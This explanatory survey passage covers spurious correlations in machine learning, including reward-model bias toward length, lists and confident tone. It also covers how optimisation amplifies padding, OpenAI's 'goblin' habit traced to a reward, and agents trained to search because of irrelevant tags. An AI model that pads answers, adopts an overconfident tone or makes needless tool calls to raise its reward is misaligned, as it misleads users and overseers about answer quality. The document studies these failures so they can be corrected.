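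A gentler remedy is *counterfactually augmented data*, for which people edit each text just enough to reverse its label. A negative review of a horror film becomes positive but still contains "horror", so that word no longer predicts the sentiment, while relevant words such as "excellent" and "awful" still do. The editors balance the irrelevant words across the labels without having to list them.

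Adding edited reviews instead of more original ones, for a total of 3,400 training reviews either way, raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 83.3% on Amazon reviews, from 72.6% to 82.8% on Twitter posts and from 84.3% to 86.6% on Yelp. The main drawback is that people have to do the editing. Kaushik and colleagues also tried four automatic rewriting methods, but on Amazon reviews BERT was less accurate with each of them than with more original reviews. Those methods date from 2020 or earlier, so current language models might do better.

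### Removing a few training examples

These remedies require someone to identify the misleading feature or to edit examples by hand. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) looked for a remedy that needs neither. They first drew a line through 100 training images of one class, 0.2% of the training set, and tested the network on images of another class that had the same line. The network assigned nearly all the test images to the wrong class when the 100 training images were the ones it found hardest to learn, but made almost no such errors when they were the easiest.

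They found the same pattern in MultiNLI after adding "never" to 100 contradictions in the training data. On examples with the other two labels that contained "never", accuracy was 67.4% when the training data had no negation words, 55.2% when the word was added to easy contradictions, and 1.0% when it was added to hard ones.

This suggests deleting the hardest examples of each class before training. Mulchandani and Kim tried it on photographs of faces in which half the men and none of the women wore eyeglasses because of how they had selected the pictures. Deleting a small share of the hardest photographs made the network much better at recognising women with glasses. In NC State's *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI*, Kim says developers can use the method without knowing which correlation is at fault.

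Deleting the hardest examples helps only when the cue is fairly weak. A strong cue makes the examples that contain it easy to learn, so the hardest examples are often the exceptions, such as waterbirds photographed over land. Deleting those would strengthen the correlation. For strong cues, Mulchandani and Kim used labels that identified the cue in each example and deleted the hardest examples only from the groups with the misleading cue.

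The deletion also has to come before training. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), networks that had already learned a rare cue still relied on it about as strongly after seventy more rounds of training without the offending examples. Selecting data in advance can remove much more than a few examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* reports better results than other leading methods with as little as 10% of the original training data.

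### Correcting a trained model

Gourabathina and colleagues developed MARLA, a method for correcting models that have already learned a misleading cue. It sets aside a fifth of the training data and gives more weight to examples for which the model assigns a low probability to the correct label. It then finds the few directions in the model's internal representation along which these examples vary most, and learns a small adjustment to the outputs using only those directions. No one has to specify the cue or the affected groups.

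These are the main results for pruning and MARLA. The pruning results are for the version that uses labels for the cue:

| Method | Correlation tested | Kind | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Bird type and background | Incidental | 74.8% → 90.9% | 98.1% → 92.5% |
| Pruning | Negation and contradiction | Context-dependent | 65.9% → 75.9% | 82.8% → 81.1% |
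| MARLA | Bird type and background | Incidental | 69.1% → 90.1% | 84.1% → 93.7% |
| MARLA | Negation and contradiction | Context-dependent | 66.4% → 69.7% | 81.0% → 81.2% |
| MARLA | Patient groups in chest X-rays | Unclear | 41.7% → 75.3% | 88.6% → 79.6% |

For the birds, pruning appears to lower average accuracy and MARLA to raise it, but the two averages weight the groups differently. Mulchandani and Kim weighted them as in the training data, where most birds appear against their usual background. Gourabathina and colleagues used a test set in which each type of bird appears equally often against both backgrounds. The first average therefore includes the accuracy lost by giving up a correlation that still holds, most of which the second leaves out.

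The loss in average accuracy also depends on the method. Mulchandani and Kim list results for an earlier technique that retrains only a network's final layer on balanced data. Its accuracy was 90.2% on the worst bird group and 97.0% on average, and that average was only about one point below ordinary training.

MARLA helped much less with negation than with backgrounds, which is consistent with Joshi and colleagues' finding that features like negation are harder to deal with. In the X-ray test, the weak groups may have had rare diseases or too few training images, so the result doesn't show that MARLA removed a misleading cue. The method also relies on the model's errors to identify the right problem, so mislabelled examples could misdirect it. It cannot supply a core feature the model never learned to represent.

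In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) correct a language model's answers one at a time, without retraining it. They asked a model with 8 billion parameters whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. Changing one word indicating the patient's gender changed the answer in 25.1% of cases overall, and in 53.5% for hypertension. Some of these diseases, such as gout, are more common in one sex, so the correlation may well be real among patients, but the answer should depend on the evidence in the summary.

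The method tracks whether the model favours "yes" or "no" at successive layers. If an early preference grows stronger, the method pushes the answer further in that direction. If an early preference for "yes" doesn't grow, the method pushes the answer towards "no". If the early and late layers disagree, the method leaves the answer unchanged.

This corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. The net gain was 201 correct answers out of roughly 17,000, which raised average accuracy by about one percentage point. Choosing which answers to change was essential, because applying the correction to every answer made 6.4% of the correct "yes" answers wrong instead of 0.1%. Asking the model to reason step by step corrected 35.7% of errors but made 47.5% of correct answers wrong.

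Afterwards, changing the gender word still altered 21.5% of answers, so most of the reliance remained, and for two diseases it increased. The method did better on a second incidental correlation, between drug use and mentions of alcohol or smoking, reducing the share of inconsistent answers from 31.7% to 16.8%. Sakib and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may respond differently.

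## Does the distinction still apply to models trained on most of the web?

Correcting an artefact at its source requires knowing which dataset it came from. This is harder for a large language model because it learns in stages. Developers first *pretrain* it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. They then adjust it with much smaller sets of example answers, human ratings and practice tasks. Even web collections are selective, so pretraining can introduce correlations peculiar to its dataset, and each later stage adds a dataset of its own. If pretraining covered everything that people had ever written, the only correlations in its data would be those that hold in the world.

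### Web data are still a selection

C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb are large pretraining datasets taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their makers used similar steps to remove duplicates and low-quality text. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a small language model to identify which dataset a passage came from. It was right for 74.8% of new passages, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Formatting explains part of this accuracy. When another model reworded passages from C4 and FineWeb and removed unnecessary formatting, accuracy at telling those two apart fell from 87% to 66%.

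These differences affect pretraining directly, because the label in pretraining is the next word. Mansour and Heckel measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of words a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. On RefinedWeb text, a model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 46.1, compared with 35.1 for one trained on RefinedWeb and 37.4 for one trained on a mixture of seven collections. Filtering therefore creates artefacts even at this scale, though mixing collections removes much of the problem. The models were tiny by current standards, and learning a collection's layout may have little effect on the answers users care about.

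Other correlations would probably appear in any large collection. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with captions, relies heavily on railway tracks to recognise trains. Tracks usually accompany trains, so this correlation is incidental. However, background effects are easy to overstate. *SwordBench* (2026) describes a test in which CLIP models did much worse on animals in unusual places, such as polar bears on grass. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that a gap in performance remained after the researchers removed the backgrounds, so the animals themselves were probably harder to recognise in some of those pictures.

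### SpuriVerse

A developer can't list every correlation in a web-sized collection and test each one. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's mistakes instead:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, and it got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then judged which errors a misleading feature could explain, and proposed the feature. This left 1,717 questions, of which human reviewers accepted 194.
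3. For each question, the researchers generated ten images with the feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same in all twenty.
4. They kept the question if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate when the feature was present.

The result was 124 kinds of error, each with one original question and ten generated images that contain the misleading feature. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine and the model answers that it is raining. Umbrellas usually accompany rain, so this correlation also holds outside the training data. But in 37% of the cases, the model answered according to the most conspicuous thing in the picture, which may not reflect a correlation in the training data.

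On the original questions, none of the 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested did better than random guessing, which would score 40.7%. Two open models tied for the best score, 37.9%, and the best commercial model scored 37.1%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

The scores are low partly because the researchers chose only questions that had already misled GPT-4o. The generated images are a fairer test, and on those the best model, o4-mini, scored 51.5%. Some of the 124 cases may also have passed the last step by chance. With only ten images of each type, a model that got half the images right regardless of the feature would have about a 13% chance of showing a gap of at least 30 points.

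Yang and colleagues then trained two models on some kinds of error and tested them on others:

| Extra training | Llama, unseen kinds | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, unseen kinds | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original questions | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

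They conclude that models can learn a general skill of ignoring misleading features, and that the drop in performance on ordinary questions shows how much the models had depended on shortcuts. But the models may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer, because the answer suggested by the prominent feature is always wrong in the generated images. That rule would work on unseen kinds of error and fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. If the models did learn this rule, the extra training data introduced a new artefact.

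### Newer models and rabbits with four ears

The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, on the correlation between a kind of object and its usual number of parts, which is even more dependable than the one between umbrellas and rain. They generated 554 pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four, and asked the models to count that part.

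In the real world, an animal's species predicts its number of ears almost perfectly, but the correct answer here depends on the picture and changes when the picture is altered. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on normal pictures and 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones.

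People are more likely to encounter a dog with three legs than a rabbit with four ears. The models did worst when a part was missing, giving the usual number for about two-thirds of those pictures, compared with 22% to 36% of pictures with parts added. Alzahrani and colleagues ran the main test with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off. Turning it on raised accuracy on altered pictures by about four points in the four models where they tried it.

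### Artefacts from later training

The later stages use smaller datasets that people design for particular purposes, so these can contain artefacts for the same reasons SNLI did. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) gave each subject area its own sentence pattern, then trained OLMo-2, an open language model, on facts written in those patterns. The largest version was right 94% of the time when a question used its subject's usual pattern, but only 40% of the time when it used another subject's. It still gave the original answer 93% of the time after the team replaced key words with their opposites, which changed what the question asked for.

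Existing models show signs of the same problem. On a language-inference dataset, borrowing the wording from another task lowered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 from 61% to 46%, but lowered that of the much larger Llama-4-Maverick only from 84% to 81%.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an artefact that affected a commercial product. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. Investigators traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the training datasets they checked, this reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

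The habit also spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI found many creature words in the example answers for training GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which a model's outputs become training data and reinforce the habit. Nothing in ordinary writing links goblins to good answers, so this correlation came from the reward.

### Agents that search because of a tag

An *agent* is a model that takes actions, such as searching the web or running code. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents can learn to choose a tool for an irrelevant reason. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for running Python code. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and receives a reward for correct ones.

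In each training run, they added one cue to all the factual questions and none of the maths problems. The three cues were a tag resembling an entry in a web index, a tag with the word "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of them affects whether a question needs a search. They then gave the agent maths problems with and without the cue, and measured how often it searched:

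| Cue | Maths test | Without cue | With cue | With cue, after extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | DeepMath | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
| Web-index tag | GSM8K | 0.9% | 40.1% | 0.2% |
| "Reference" tag | DeepMath | 1.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| "Reference" tag | GSM8K | 1.2% | 21.3% | 0.1% |
| Answer tags | DeepMath | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% |
| Answer tags | GSM8K | 0.0% | 9.5% | 0.3% |

Before training, the cues had almost no effect on searching. After training, the web-index tag raised the search rate on GSM8K by 39.2 percentage points, but accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without. An agent can search unnecessarily, ignore the results and still answer correctly, so a test of final answers alone could miss the unnecessary searches.

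In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues added programming cues, such as the header of a code notebook, to the maths problems in training, but the agent did not clearly learn to run Python on factual questions. They suggest that an agent forms such a habit only with a tool it has learned to use well. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, but accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%.

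The effect also depended on the cue's meaning. Programming cues on the factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points, far less than the search-related cues did. The model may already have associated references and web indexes with searching from pretraining. If so, a correlation from the wider world made an artefact of the small dataset easier to learn.

The effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. The answer-tag cue raised the search rate on DeepMath by 21.7 points when it always accompanied factual questions in training, and by 11.7 points when it did so 80% of the time. At 70% there was no increase. This apparent threshold comes from a single cue, and the researchers ran each experiment only once, so it may not apply to other agents.

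To stop the needless searches, they changed the reward. Another language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for each unnecessary one:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

A correct answer with one needless search therefore earned 0.5 instead of 1. This almost eliminated the searches (last column of the table), and accuracy on maths did not fall overall. But the reported results with this reward cover only maths problems, where searching is never useful. A fuller test would include problems that contain the cue and do need a search, to check that the agent still searches when necessary.

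### Memories as a small dataset

Some agents store notes about past tasks and retrieve them later. Each agent then has a small dataset that depends on what it happened to do and what it chose to keep. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) looked for three kinds of spurious correlation in such memories:

- *A recorded common cause.* A task to heat food leads an agent to retrieve memories that mention a microwave, and also makes "go to the microwave" the right action. The agent may learn to go there whenever a memory mentions one.
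- *An unrecorded common cause.* A user's unstated preference affects both what the agent stores and which action is right.
- *Selective storage.* The agent stores only some experiences, and this creates a correlation among the stored ones.

Suppose that an agent has made 100 purchases, 25 of each combination of cheap or expensive and liked or disliked. It stores only the purchases that were cheap, liked by the user, or both. All 25 of the stored expensive purchases were liked, compared with only half of the 50 cheap ones. Selective storage has made price seem to predict satisfaction, although the two were unrelated across all 100 purchases.

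The researchers tested four memory systems with three language models on household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. Memory improved accuracy but also made the agents act on spurious patterns more often. These are the results for one model, Qwen3.6-27B, on household tasks:

| Measure | No memory | With AriGraph memory |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original tasks | 51.9% | 86.2% |
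| Spurious reasoning, recorded cause | 10.6% | 52.7% |
| Spurious reasoning, unrecorded cause | 7.3% | 77.4% |
| Spurious reasoning, selective storage | 15.8% | 45.8% |

A system that is good at finding related memories will also find misleadingly related ones. The effects can last because an action based on a misleading memory may become a new memory. In many cases, accuracy was still lower several steps later.

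The study counts a correlation as spurious if no causal path connects the two things, so some of these patterns may be harmless. The microwave rule, for example, works if the agent only retrieves such memories during heating tasks, but fails if the agent retrieves one while looking for something to put in the fridge.

The proposed remedy, CAMEL, takes the list of numbers that represents each memory and subtracts the average for all memories from the same step. This removes what the memories share because of their setting. CAMEL decides what to store without considering whether the action succeeded, and when retrieving memories, it favours those whose relevance does not depend on the setting. With Llama-4 and AriGraph on household tasks, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 83.2%, and the rate of spurious reasoning for unrecorded causes fell from 61.8% to 42.5%. Subtracting the average could also remove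 useful information that all memories from a step share, although accuracy did not fall in these tests.

### Do people really prefer longer answers?

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred one a higher score. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

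1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

Reward models often give high scores to long answers, lists and bold text. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe and receives a superficial bulleted list, because lists had often accompanied thorough answers in the training data.

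*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a popular training set. When only one of the two answers contained a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.64. A reward model that estimated this modest preference accurately, and had no other information, would rank the answer with the list higher every time.

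Whether such a correlation is spurious depends partly on what the label means. If it means "the answer people prefer", there are at least three possible explanations for a link with length:

| Why longer answers win | If only the length changes | Kind of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The raters' instructions or habits favoured length | These raters prefer the longer version, but users don't | Artefact |
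| Longer answers usually contain more useful detail | People don't prefer the longer version | Incidental |
| Users like longer answers | Users prefer the longer version | Relevant |

To distinguish between these explanations, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to change one feature at a time and asked people which version they preferred. Reward models' choices differed from the majority human choice on only about 15% of the pairs that tested lists, so people must usually have preferred the lists too. For jargon and for vague claims, the figure was above 50%. The models' preference for lists therefore seems to partly reflect a real human preference, while jargon seems to be mostly a misleading cue. The human judgements covered only 100 questions per feature, and a format that suits a simple question may not suit an essay.

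Length is harder to classify. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, the preferred answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that spurious correlation alone is a poor explanation for the preference for length, because length is tied to how much information an answer contains. The paper aims to prevent extra words alone from making a wrong answer score higher than a correct one, not to remove every effect of length on the score. This treats length as legitimate evidence of detail but irrelevant to whether a sum is right.

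The exceptions are a useful test here, as with cows on sand. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected real votes in which users preferred the shorter of two answers, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relied on length would do badly on these pairs.

### What happens when a model optimises a cue

A classifier that relies on grass doesn't put more cows on grass. A language model that trains against a reward model does change the answers that the reward model will score. In the standard method, training stops the model from moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to

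e^(score / β)

where a smaller β allows larger changes. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers contain padding, and that padding adds 0.2 to the score but nothing to the quality. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a padded answer by e², or about 7.4, and the share of padded answers rises to 45%. If β is 0.05, it rises to 86%. Length may have been a fair sign of quality in the original answers, but it stops being one when the model adds words just to raise its score.

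Penalising length can create a different problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for each word fragment it produced. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy about the same.

Lamparth and colleagues argue that the model compensated by exploiting a confident tone, which the reward model also favoured. A length penalty may also discourage expressions of doubt more directly, because they add words.

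A check on a fixed set of answers would not reveal the change, because the model starts to produce different answers only after training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on fixed data can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the reliance to another feature or reduces quality, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting preferences, and none reported enough evidence to rule out these failures. They recommend training or selecting answers with the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness in the new answers.

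### Testing a model when its training data are secret

Developers of commercial models rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot count how often a feature accompanied a label. They can still answer most of the questions that matter to a user:

| Question | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Does the model use the feature? | Edit the feature and compare the outputs |
| Does the correct label depend on it? | Ask people to label the edited examples |
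| Does the correlation hold where people will use the model? | Measure it in new data from that setting |
| Was the correlation in the training data? | Look for indirect signs in the model's outputs |
| Which stage of training created it? | Compare versions from before and after that stage, if both are available |

Neither SpuriVerse nor *CounterCount* required access to any model's training data. An even simpler test is to remove the image. The Decoder reports a Stanford study in which models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro kept 70% to 80% of their scores on image benchmarks when they were given no images. Either the questions contain clues to their answers, or the models must have already learned what such pictures usually show. The result does not establish which explanation is right, or prove that the models don't use images when they have them.

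*SPELUNKA* (2026) aims to find unexpected associations in models that handle images and text, and to name them, without first choosing a classification task.

A model's outputs can also reveal something about its training data. Mansour and Heckel found that a classifier trained to recognise pretraining collections could also recognise text from models trained on them, and could estimate the proportions when a model was trained on a mixture. They also found that GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-V3's answers to one set of prompts were unusually hard to tell apart. This may be because DeepSeek-V3 was trained on GPT-4o's answers to those prompts, but similar training methods might also produce similar answers.

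The goblin case shows the limits of outside testing. Users could count the creature words, see that they were most common with the Nerdy personality, and tell that the habit didn't help make answers correct. But only OpenAI could compare the scores in its training runs and find the reward responsible. It removed that reward and filtered the creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product to discourage the habit in that model.
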